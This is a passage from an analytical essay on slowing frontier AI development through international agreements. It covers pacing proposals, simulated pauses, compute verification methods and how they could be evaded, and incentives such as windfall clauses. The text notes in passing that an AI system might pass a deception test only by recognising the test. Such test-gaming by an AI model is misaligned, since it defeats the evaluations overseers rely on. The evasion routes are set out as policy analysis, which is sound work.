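How a country slows down also matters. Gan simulates a rule that makes the leader's researchers use an AI model from some months earlier instead of the newest one. With no rival, this lowers the leader's risk from 75 to 68 per cent. But if the follower keeps racing, the rule raises the combined risk from 80 to 87 per cent, assuming both dangers end once either country finishes. The rule delays the leader most near the end, when systems are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to build an equally dangerous system.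 The leader does better if it slows down throughout. When it limits capability research to 5 per cent of its computing power and gives 25 per cent to safety, the combined risk is 41 per cent.

The exact percentages are illustrative, since they depend on the scenario's estimates and on Gan's assumptions about safety research. If reaching the most capable AI takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, and the first to finish again ends both dangers, racing carries a risk of 87 per cent. A 24-month mutual pause is still much safer, but leaves a risk of 26 per cent.

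### What the proposals would limit

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes pacing as choosing how fast to develop AI, speeding up when security and resilience are adequate and slowing down when they are not. He complains that nobody knows how this would work in practice. The main proposals differ in what they limit, how long the limit lasts and what would end it.

Amodei set out a three-step plan in September 2026. In the first step, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance without checks, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The steps do not have to happen in this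 order. He does not want companies to stop training models, and in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Amodei's November essay makes the limits more concrete by proposing principles for American legislation. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve later ones. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes him as suggesting an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially.

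The other principle that would directly slow development sets capability thresholds. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, a commentary on the essay, that a company could not train or deploy a model above a threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, goes much further. As Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, they declare their computing power, admit inspectors to their data centres and train models only in facilities that auditors check.

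In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risks of superintelligence, published the most restrictive of these proposals, a draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Members of a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI that is safe.

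| Proposal | What it limits | How long the limit lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's speed limit | Using a much more capable model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days for each such model at first | The wait expires, unless an agency has extended it |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | Training or deploying models above a threshold | No fixed period | Safety and security catch up |
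| Plan A | Capability beyond that of top human experts | Five years | The restart in 2040 |
| MIRI's draft | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | No fixed period | Development can proceed without catastrophic risk |

A limit on computing power is relatively easy to define, but researchers may find ways to build more capable AI with the same amount. This is one reason for MIRI's draft to restrict research too, which would mean policing ideas as well as machines. A limit on capability is closer to what people worry about, but it relies on tests that AI systems may be able to recognise. A waiting period avoids both problems, provided someone can see what a company is doing with its newest model.

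A limit on development can end on a fixed date or when a condition is met. With a fixed date such as 2040, every party knows how much it is giving up, but safety research may not be ready by then. A condition such as "without catastrophic risk" ties the restart to safety, but the parties have to agree on when they have met it. A government that believed it had already solved the safety problem would want to restart while its rival was still waiting.

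A short waiting period might barely change the programme head's q. If both rivals have to wait 90 days, she gets more time for safety work, but their relative positions stay much the same and one of them will still go first. A pause that stopped both sides short of a dangerous system would lower q much more, for as long as it lasted.

### How much time a speed limit would gain

Anthropic has begun testing a shorter version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research that makes future AI more capable, though it can still use it for safety and security work. The company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, or later if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety.

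The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 days to pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors. According to Parekh, Amodei says that even six weeks is a long delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Häggström, who wants companies to stop, argues that the 14-day wait would achieve little. If AI that Anthropic cannot control is six model generations away, six waits add up to 84 days. He compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

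On the same assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months. This is close to the extra year or two that Amodei believes could greatly reduce the danger. But both totals hold only if progress stops during the waits, and researchers could keep working with the previous model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Removing that help would roughly halve the pace, so replacing the newest model with a slightly older one for a few months would slow it by less. To gain a full year, an agency would probably have to use its power to extend the waits.

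### The cost of delayed benefits

One objection to any slowdown is that people will have to wait longer for AI's potential benefits, including cures for diseases. A pause need not take away the AI people already have, which partly answers this objection. In Gan's simulated pause, the leader still uses 45 per cent of its computing power to serve customers, the same share as before. Doctors and scientists could keep using existing systems, though they would have to wait for any discovery that needed a more capable one.

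The answer also depends on how long the pause has already lasted. In the simulations where the first to finish ends both dangers, extending a mutual pause from one year to two lowers the risk of catastrophe from 27 to 7 per cent. Someone who considered a future after a catastrophe worthless would accept the second year unless the delay reduced the value of a good future by more than about a fifth. A fourth year lowers the risk only from 2.3 to 1.5 per cent, so it would be worthwhile only if the delay reduced that value by less than 1 per cent. The objection is therefore weak against a short pause at a dangerous moment but becomes stronger as the pause continues and the remaining danger shrinks.

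### Progress stored up during a pause

Critics also worry that AI progress would surge as soon as a pause ended, because companies could keep buying chips while they were barred from using them to train better models. Leicht considers it a "blunder" to halt AI progress and then resume it in a worse position.

In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, so after a 24-month pause each country has 16 times as much. He assumes that this makes research four times as fast at a given level of capability. By his formulas, development that would have taken 18 months without the pause then takes about six and a half. The two-year pause therefore delays the most capable AI by only about a year, and people have much less time to react once the pause ends.

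Even so, the simulated pause greatly reduces the danger, because what the leader learns about safety outweighs the faster restart. The result depends on whether safety research works that well. If the leader pauses alone for a year and uses the freed computing power to serve customers instead of for safety research, the risk of catastrophe falls only from 80 to 71 per cent. Safety researchers might also learn less as a pause went on, because they would have no new models to study.

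An agreement could reduce the rush at the end of a pause by also limiting how many chips the parties add during it, or by making them restart at a controlled speed. One reason to prefer slowing down to pausing is that researchers could study systems as they gradually become more capable. But both sides would still have active frontier programmes, so each would find it harder to tell whether the other was going faster than it had promised.

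### Whether a secure lead would be safer

Some people would rather have a careful country stay far ahead than rely on a rival's promise, because that country could then slow down whenever it needed to without anyone's permission. Gan's simulations partly support this view. In them, a country with a six-month lead can pause alone for 12 months and achieve almost as much as both countries would by pausing for the same period.

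If the leader halved the rate at which its ideas spread to the follower, for example through better security, its larger lead would let it pause for about 15 months, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 29 to 18 per cent. This is still more than twice the risk after a 24-month mutual pause, and Gan leaves out the cost and difficulty of the security measures. All these figures assume that the first to finish ends both dangers. If the follower completes its programme, a 12-month pause by the leader leaves a 94 per cent chance of catastrophe, because the leader's precautions do not make the follower's system safe.

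A lead also improves safety only if the leader uses it to slow down. In the simulation where both countries race, the leader keeps its lead throughout and the risk is still 80 per cent. Commercial pressure could make a real leader hold on to its lead too. Without an agreement or a domestic rule, its rivals and its own public would have only its word that it would slow down in time.

Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports his reply to those who fear that slowing down would let China win, which is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. That might be enough for American companies to begin slowing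 down before China agrees to anything, but it would be too short for a pause as long as the five years in Plan A.

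## Verification: detecting a breach in time

A pause that lasts for years has to bind both rivals, and neither will hold back for long on a promise alone. Each needs verification, meaning ways to check that the other is keeping the agreement. The danger is a breakout, in which one party secretly keeps developing its AI during the pause. The other party then has a limited time, called its response window, to detect the breakout and act before it becomes decisive. Evidence that arrives after that is of little use.

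### What inspectors could observe

Training a frontier system takes thousands of specialised chips, buildings to house them and a great deal of electricity, all of which are easier to detect than an algorithm. It also involves hundreds of people and produces records that inspectors could examine.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: monitoring known chips, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. They expect the third to fail first as AI comes to need less computing power.

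New chips are relatively easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these processors need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a data centre. If a factory refused to cooperate, the parties could try to halt its production.

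Chips sold before an agreement are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the chips.

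Smaller data centres are easier to hide. Researchers often measure their size in H100s, after a widely used Nvidia chip. A site equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place beside such a small building. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the whole site fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones in the sample.

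Those results are for sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined government could hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, though hiding a number near the upper end would be difficult.

MIRI's draft agreement would monitor any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s. A group near that threshold is far too small for a satellite to find, so the agreement would have to rely on tracing chips and on people who know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also recommend tracing chips instead of searching for secret data centres. They expect developers to be able to spread one training run over many sites, so that 20 sites with 5,000 chips each could do the work of one with 100,000. A government determined to cheat could afford this even if it cost 30 per cent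 more.

### Six layers of verification

Finding a data centre does not reveal what its owner is doing with it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose that each party declare its large groups of chips and what it uses them for. Inspectors would then check four things:

- that the declared work took place as described
- that this work complied with the rules
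- that the declared data centres were not also doing undeclared work
- that the party had not left any large group of chips out of its declaration

Anyone trying to cheat will look for the easiest of these checks to evade, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle carry out all four checks.

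| Layer | What it could catch | How a cheat might get round it | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Work that differs from the declaration | Exploit a flaw or a hidden back door in the chip | Early versions exist but are probably hackable |
| Taps on the connections between chips | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Encrypt the traffic or tamper with the taps | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
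| Power meters and other sensors, with re-running of declared work | Unexplained computing, or results that inspectors cannot reproduce | Keep secret work within the margin of error, or forge records | Needs further research and computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that an employee knows about | Use a small, loyal and closely watched team | Could begin with little preparation |
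| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of what a site does | Use staff who can lie convincingly | Could begin with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret programmes | Use counterintelligence and keep the team small | Already in use for other purposes |

The layer inside the chips would give inspectors the most detail. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting with unapproved system software. The approved software could make the chip sign a record of each job, showing which code and data produced which model. But inspectors would have to trust hardware that a rival might have designed, made or tampered with. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in security technologies of this kind made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Fixing a hardware flaw can require replacing the chip, and Baker and colleagues estimate that 4 million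 new H100s would cost about $120 billion.

Separate devices, such as power meters, avoid some of this problem because inspectors can add them to existing chips. If a company declared jobs that should have kept its chips busy for 70 per cent of the month, but meter readings suggested that they ran at full capacity throughout, it would have to explain the other 30 per cent. Inspectors could also repeat randomly chosen parts of a declared training run to see whether they got the same result.

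*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy, but only on computers whose operators were not trying to fool it. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises training as something else.

The three layers that rely on people need less new technology. Many people work on a frontier system, with OpenAI listing 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listing 1,254 for Gemini. These layers also protect the technical ones, since any engineer who helps to tamper with a chip might disclose it. But as AI agents take over research, a secret programme will need fewer people. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to train AI engineers to report violations themselves, although a developer that cheats could remove this training.

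Several weak layers of verification can together be fairly strong. If three independent layers each have a 30 per cent chance of catching a breakout, the chance that at least one catches it is 66 per cent. The benefit is smaller if one trick, such as keeping the whole project to a dozen trusted people, defeats several layers.

### Cameras, slow connections and guarantee processors

Scher and Thiergart point out that governments can often use access in place of technology. Governments could begin registering chips within a year if they let foreign inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody moved them. Ways for chips to report their own location would take longer, probably two to four years.

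One of the more promising ideas is to limit the connections between chips. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. The slow connections could carry the text of a conversation with a user, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a big model together. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them on camera without seeing any of the company's code. But the limits might also prevent permitted uses such as generating video, and researchers may invent training methods that need less communication.

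A more flexible approach is to put a small, secure computer beside each AI chip, inside a sealed enclosure that disables the chip if anyone breaks in. Engineers call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, and the small computer is its guarantee processor. This processor could record what the chip does, control which other chips it works with, or stop it when its licence expires. The parties could update the processor's rules as AI changes. Scher and Thiergart estimated, with low confidence, that the full design was two to five years away if governments were as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

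Both sides would have to trust the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rivals could design it together and justify every design choice to each other, which would make a back door harder to insert. If they could not cooperate that closely, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different results. Neither side would then have to trust the other's processor, but both would still have to trust the enclosure.

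Aarne and Petrie would also test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a cheat slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one. With 5,000, the chance would be over 99 per cent. Sampling is therefore a good defence against a secret training run, which needs many chips, but not against someone copying a powerful model out of a monitored data centre, which might take only one compromised device.

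In April 2026, Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most were the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that securely measure their own use would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. If work had begun that month, the chips would be ready between late 2031 and 2034, possibly in time for the pause Plan A schedules for 2035. Governments that wanted to pause sooner would have to rely mainly on inspectors, cameras, informants and spies.

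### How much monitoring an agreement needs

Verification can deter breakouts even if it would miss some. Alongside the simulations of a pause, Gan uses a game-theoretic model of two countries to work out how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive and whether the countries would be willing to pay for it.

Each country can pause or advance, and the outcomes have these values for it:

| Outcome | Value |
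|---|---|
| Cooperation, with both pausing | 2.5 |
| A breakout that the rival does not answer | 3.2 |
| A contested race, with both advancing | 1.0 |
| Waiting while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Gan derives these values from assumptions about governments' priorities. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and sole control of the most advanced AI is worth another 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both countries cooperate, each expects half the control, so the outcome is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. A successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2.

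Without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries advance and get 1.0.

Now suppose that they set up a monitoring system. If one country breaks out, the system uncovers it at an average rate of m findings a month. The other country has a response window of w months. If it learns of the breakout within that time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets only the 1.0 of a contested race. The chance that the cheat escapes detection for the whole window is e^(−mw), so a breakout is worth:

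1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw)

A country has no reason to cheat if this is no more than 2.5, which requires:

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w

With a 12-month window, the answer is about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

The burden of monitoring also has to be smaller than the benefit of cooperation. Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Cooperation raises that payoff by 1.5 compared with a race, so neither country will agree to an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Deterrence requires only 0.032, so the countries can agree on a rate high enough to deter a breach.

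This amount of monitoring gives only a 32 per cent chance of detecting a breakout in time, but that is enough to deter cheating. Being caught reduces a cheat's payoff from the 2.5 it would get by cooperating to 1.0, a loss of 1.5, whereas succeeding adds only 0.7.

A breakout attempt would still have a 68 per cent chance of success. The monitoring deters cheating by making it not worth the risk, so it offers little protection against a government that misjudges the odds or values success more than Gan assumes. If a successful breakout were worth 4 instead of 3.2, deterrence would need 0.058 findings a month, slightly more than the countries would pay for. Cutting the chance of success to 10 per cent would take 0.19 findings a month and cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

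Deterrence also depends on a believable threat to restart. In the example the threat is believable, because a country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by continuing to wait. If a race were as dangerous as in Gan's simulations, countries would have a strong reason to sign an agreement, but the leader would rather keep waiting than restart and double the danger. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes believable after about six months. With the original monitoring cost, the agreement can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

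Even with enough monitoring, nothing in the game guarantees cooperation. If each country expects the other to advance, both will still do so.

### Why the response window shrinks

Gan's most important result is that an agreement can become harder to keep even if everyone complies. Both countries stop improving their AI during the pause, so the gap between them does not change. But they keep adding chips, so a follower that breaks the agreement two years into the pause has far more computing power than it had at the start and can reach the level where the leader paused faster.

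| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Findings needed per month | Most that both will pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.056 |

When the window falls below about 6.9 months, at month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause, the agreement needs more monitoring than the countries will pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could hold until month 31.8. By then, so little of the pause would remain that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up, and the game would no longer apply. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to it.

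Detection that is fast enough at the start of a pause can therefore become too slow later. If inspectors take ten months to discover a breakout, the leader would have two months to spare at the start of the pause. A year into the pause, the follower would overtake the leader before inspectors discovered the breakout.

Delays after discovery also shorten the time the agreement can hold. If the leader needs one month to restart, it can hold only until month 14.8, and if the leader needs two, until month 10.9. Gan assumes that every finding is true and public. Real evidence is often ambiguous, and Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could respond by asking for an explanation, then investigating, then demanding a temporary shutdown. Each step makes a mistaken accusation less likely but uses some of the response window. The parties could save time by agreeing in advance how long each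 step may take.

In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, and the result is sensitive to that rate. Ansari cites a similar pace for the computing power used to train frontier systems, but a country's total chip supply could grow faster or more slowly.

Under Gan's equations, the agreement would hold until about month 27, instead of month 18.9, if the doubling time were nine months. Gan finds that it would fail after month 10.9 if the doubling time were three months. How fast a country could actually add chips depends partly on its own factories and on other countries' export controls.

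The calculation also assumes that a secret programme can use the growing supply of chips. If inspectors followed every new chip to a monitored site, a cheating party would have mainly the chips it had hidden at the start, and the response window should shrink more slowly. The parties could also limit chip production. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such a limit.

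Closely matched rivals have less time to respond. If the follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, because it would depend less on copying the leader's ideas. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The countries wouldn't pay for that much at the original cost, but they could at least begin an agreement if monitoring cost half as much.

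The agreement could also include a commitment to safety research. If inspectors confirmed that the follower was doing as much of it as the leader, cooperation would become safer and therefore more valuable to both. In Gan's example, the agreement then lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

All these dates depend on what counts as a decisive breakout. Gan assumes that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower overtakes it. In the simulation, however, a leader that noticed nothing and waited the full 36 months would still be the first to reach the most capable AI, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The danger is therefore what the follower could do with a temporary lead, such as using its AI to attack the leader's computers.

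### When openness is itself a danger

The security risks of monitoring may matter more than its expense. According to Gan's summary, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to confirm compliance can threaten a country's security. On this view, an agreement is possible only if some level of access would reassure a rival without giving it a dangerous advantage.

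AI agreements could be hard to verify because the information that shows compliance can also do harm. An inspector who checks that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may need to know what its chips are running. The same access could let the inspector's government steal the model or its training methods. A list of data centres could help a saboteur choose targets. Even accurate reports of progress can be risky, since models of AI races suggest that a government may hurry when it learns that its rival is close behind.

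Gan's game leaves out the harm to a country's security from exposing its data centres to inspectors. At the start of the pause, enough monitoring to deter a breakout costs each country about 0.86 of the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, which leaves 0.64. If either country thought the harm to its security would exceed 0.64, it would refuse the agreement.

Engineers have tried to design checks that reveal very little. With a method called confidential computing, a developer and an inspector each supply encrypted information to a program that both have examined. The program tests the model and releases only the result, so the inspector never sees the model and the developer never sees the test questions. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology organisation.

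Baker and colleagues also describe "trusted clusters", small groups of computers on which inspectors could repeat parts of a training run. The inspectors would supply and operate the machines, while the country under inspection would guard the room and control what information left it. An answer of "compliant" or "not compliant" is too short to carry a stolen model out of the room. AI auditors might eventually do some of this work, since their operators could erase what they had learned.

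These methods could make the trade-off much less severe, but they depend on secure hardware. A government that can break into the chips could steal the secrets the chips protect or fake the results. The monitoring devices could also hide tools for spying. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides examine the designs, take apart a random sample of devices, and limit the data each device can send.

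Simpler checks expose less sensitive information. Cameras can monitor cables without recording code, and a chip could report its approximate location rather than an exact address. A cautious government might accept these checks first and allow closer inspection only as the technology proved reliable.

Devices that can switch chips off are harder to accept because a rival that gained control of them could disable a country's AI during a crisis. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

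### What verification cannot establish

If these methods work, they can show roughly how many chips each party has, where most of them are, and how much computing went into each large training run. They can also confirm that a company tested the same model it is using. That would be enough to enforce a limit on large training runs, for as long as dangerous systems require such runs.

This may not last, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computing. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. If that rate continued, a system that needed 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and about 1,200 in four. The site housing those chips would go from being hard to conceal to looking like an ordinary building to satellites. After five years, the length of the pause in Plan A, the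 system would need about 400 chips, which would fit in four containers.

Their estimate dates from 2024, and they warned that AI could speed up this kind of research. A pause might slow that research by stopping the large experiments that researchers learn from. But many ideas can come from small experiments, and if the pause still allows the use of existing AI, a company could have thousands of agents look for better algorithms. Inspectors who measured only power and data traffic might see the same pattern as when agents serve customers.

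MIRI's draft would ban some research and monitor where AI researchers work. Such monitoring would intrude much further into people's lives than counting chips, and a small group could still work in secret. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could indefinitely prevent a given capability from spreading. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems and gain time to prepare defences before others can build such systems.

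Verification also cannot show whether a system is aligned. Suppose an agreement allows a developer to deploy a system that passes a test for deception. Inspectors could prove that the developer ran the test properly on the right model and reported the true score. But a system that behaved well only because it recognised the test would still be dangerous.

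## Rewards and penalties that change the stakes

Inspectors can find out whether a rival is keeping an agreement, but the rival still needs a reason to keep it. Rewards and penalties can provide that reason by reducing the harm of losing the race and the gain from cheating.

### How much a smaller loss changes

In the formula for the acceptance threshold, W is how much the programme head minds a rival's safe victory. If the rival is certain to go first and its system carries a 20 per cent risk, her threshold is:

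p* = 0.2 + 0.8W

Cutting W from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers the threshold from 0.60 to 0.36, even though neither side slows down or makes its system safer. The release standard lowered it only to 0.525.

An agreement to share the benefits could lower her threshold further, because she would also have to share if she won. Suppose the agreement raises the value of losing from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers the value of winning from 1 to 0.9. Deploying is then worth 0.9(1 − p), waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and her threshold falls to about 0.29.

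Even if she did not mind losing, she would accept a risk of up to 20 per cent, the same as the rival's, so she would still approve the system with a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. To change that decision, the parties would also have to make the rival's system safer or convince her that the rival would wait.

Sharing can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. In the RAND example, a country gains 1.5 units by accelerating alone, which outweighs a shared harm of 1 unit. If sharing halved the gap in value between first and second place, a country would gain only 0.75 units by accelerating alone, which is less than the harm. Each country would then keep to the normal pace if it trusted the other to do the same.

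### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away a large share of any extraordinary profits it makes from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack add the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race model to see whether it would also make companies more careful.

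In their version, every company pledges a share τ of the prize to good causes. Each rates the donations on a scale, d, from 0 if giving the money away is as good as keeping it to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. The losers value the winner's donations too, so there is less difference between winning and losing. The companies then race as if their enmity, e, had shrunk to:

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

In the earlier example, a leader was 0.3 ahead of a follower and their enmity was 0.5, so the leader cut its safety level to 0.6. If d is 0.3 and both companies pledge 49 per cent of the prize, their effective enmity falls to 0.3, which is no larger than the lead, so the leader can choose full safety. It gives up about 15 per cent of the value of winning but avoids a 40 per cent chance of disaster, and its expected payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.85. The follower's payoff doubles from 0.30 to 0.60.

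Companies could also sign before they know who is ahead. For two companies with the same enmity and the same view of donations, and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, the formulas give these results:

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Each company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.58 |
| Half | 14% | 0.62 |
| All | 0% | 0.70 |

The two companies do best by pledging the whole prize, because neither then has a reason to cut safety to win it. They come out ahead as long as d is below about 0.42. A more dangerous race gives companies more reason to sign. With five companies, the chance of disaster without a clause is 45 per cent, and the limit on d rises to about 0.67. They would then sign even if they would rather see a rival win than give the money away.

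Bova and colleagues have the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company can benefit from the others' promises while keeping its own profits. Any one company can therefore block it. A leader so far ahead that it can already take full safety precautions without losing the race would be tempted to refuse, because the donations would cost it money without giving it extra protection.

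In the model, the winner can also divide the prize, like money or market share. Executives who mainly wanted the fame of being first would still have a reason to race after their company pledged all its profits. Governments have an even larger concern, which is what a rival could do to them with its AI, and donations would not address it.

### Access, security assurances and joint projects

Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of guarantee that could reassure a government that fears losing the race. One is a balance-of-power guarantee, under which no state gets far ahead of the others. The leading state might have to share access to its best models, possibly at a market price. Secure hardware could let other states run these models privately while preventing them from copying the models or removing their safeguards, and the leading state would be unable to withdraw access later.

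A stronger version would let each bloc switch off much of the other's computing power. The trailing bloc could use this veto to demand a slower pace or a share of the technology. The most ambitious version would put all frontier development into one international project. Nobody would then have a rival to beat, provided inspectors could confirm that no one was building frontier AI outside it.

Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leader keeps its lead but promises not to use it to threaten other states' survival. For example, it might agree not to develop missile defences that would make a rival's nuclear weapons useless. Leaders are likely to prefer this to sharing their technology because they give up much less.

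The follower has reason to want more than the leader's promise. Even if the leader keeps that promise for ten years, its economy and technology could advance much faster than the follower's. If it then develops a weapon nobody foresaw when the parties signed, the follower may be too weak to object. Aarne and Petrie expect followers to press for a balance of power earlier, while they still have military and economic leverage.

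Sharing access has a drawback too. A follower that can use the leader's best model may speed up its own research, and a closer race can push both sides to cut back on safety. The leader could reduce this danger by sharing medicines, energy technology and other products of AI before it shares systems that can do AI research.

### Whether a winner would keep its promise

The windfall model shows that companies would rarely want to leave the agreement during the race, but not that the winner would pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with an enormous windfall might gain enough power to obstruct the courts.

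The promise loses much of its effect if the programme head doubts it. Suppose the rival's promise would lower W from 0.5 to 0.2 if she were certain the rival would keep it, but she thinks the chance of that is only 50%. Her W is then 0.35, and her threshold is 0.48 instead of 0.36.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two difficulties. An advantage large enough to frighten other countries might also free the United States from the pressures that now make it keep its word. Its intentions could also change if new people took office or if those already in office found that domination had become easy.

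These difficulties weaken most of the usual ways to make a promise believable. A government that breaks a public promise normally loses its reputation, but a dominant one might not care. Spending heavily to show good faith doesn't help much either, because an aggressive government would gladly spend as much to avoid an attack before its AI was ready. It has even more to gain from reaching that point.

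A more promising option is a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its commitment. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many American AI chips in a country that Washington has little control over. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. The US government might still decide that domination was worth losing the chips, or try to take them back by force. To retake them, it would have to strike the host at the same time as its intended victim.

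The United States could also train its AI systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. But anyone with full access to a model can easily remove such training, and foreign governments would have to confirm that the United States had no secret models without it. Even a system that refused such requests might invent technologies that people could later misuse without its help.

As a partial answer, Aarne and Petrie suggest that AI chips could enforce a shared set of rules that no single state could change, because every change would need approval from several states. A state that won the race could still leave the agreement by making chips without these controls, but that would take time and give the others a chance to react. The greater danger is that it might find a flaw that let it bypass the controls on its own chips, then block the update that would fix the flaw.

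In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think assurances would fail. They argue that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. Patell and Guest agree that such a promise is hard to believe if everyone is certain that the United States will gain an overwhelming advantage. But real governments are less certain, and a modest assurance might be enough to keep them from drastic action. It might also need to last only until they caught up.

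The parties could avoid part of the problem by sharing benefits throughout the race. If the leader gives the follower access to each new model as it appears, the follower does not have to trust a promise about the distant future. It will notice if access stops and may still be strong enough to respond.

A country can also lower its own W, without relying on anyone's promise, by becoming more resilient. A government that expects to withstand a rival's temporary lead has less reason to rush. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

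### Sanctions for a breakout

Penalties make a breakout worth less. The victim of a breach can already threaten to restart its own programme, and it could also impose trade sanctions or cut off the supply of chips.

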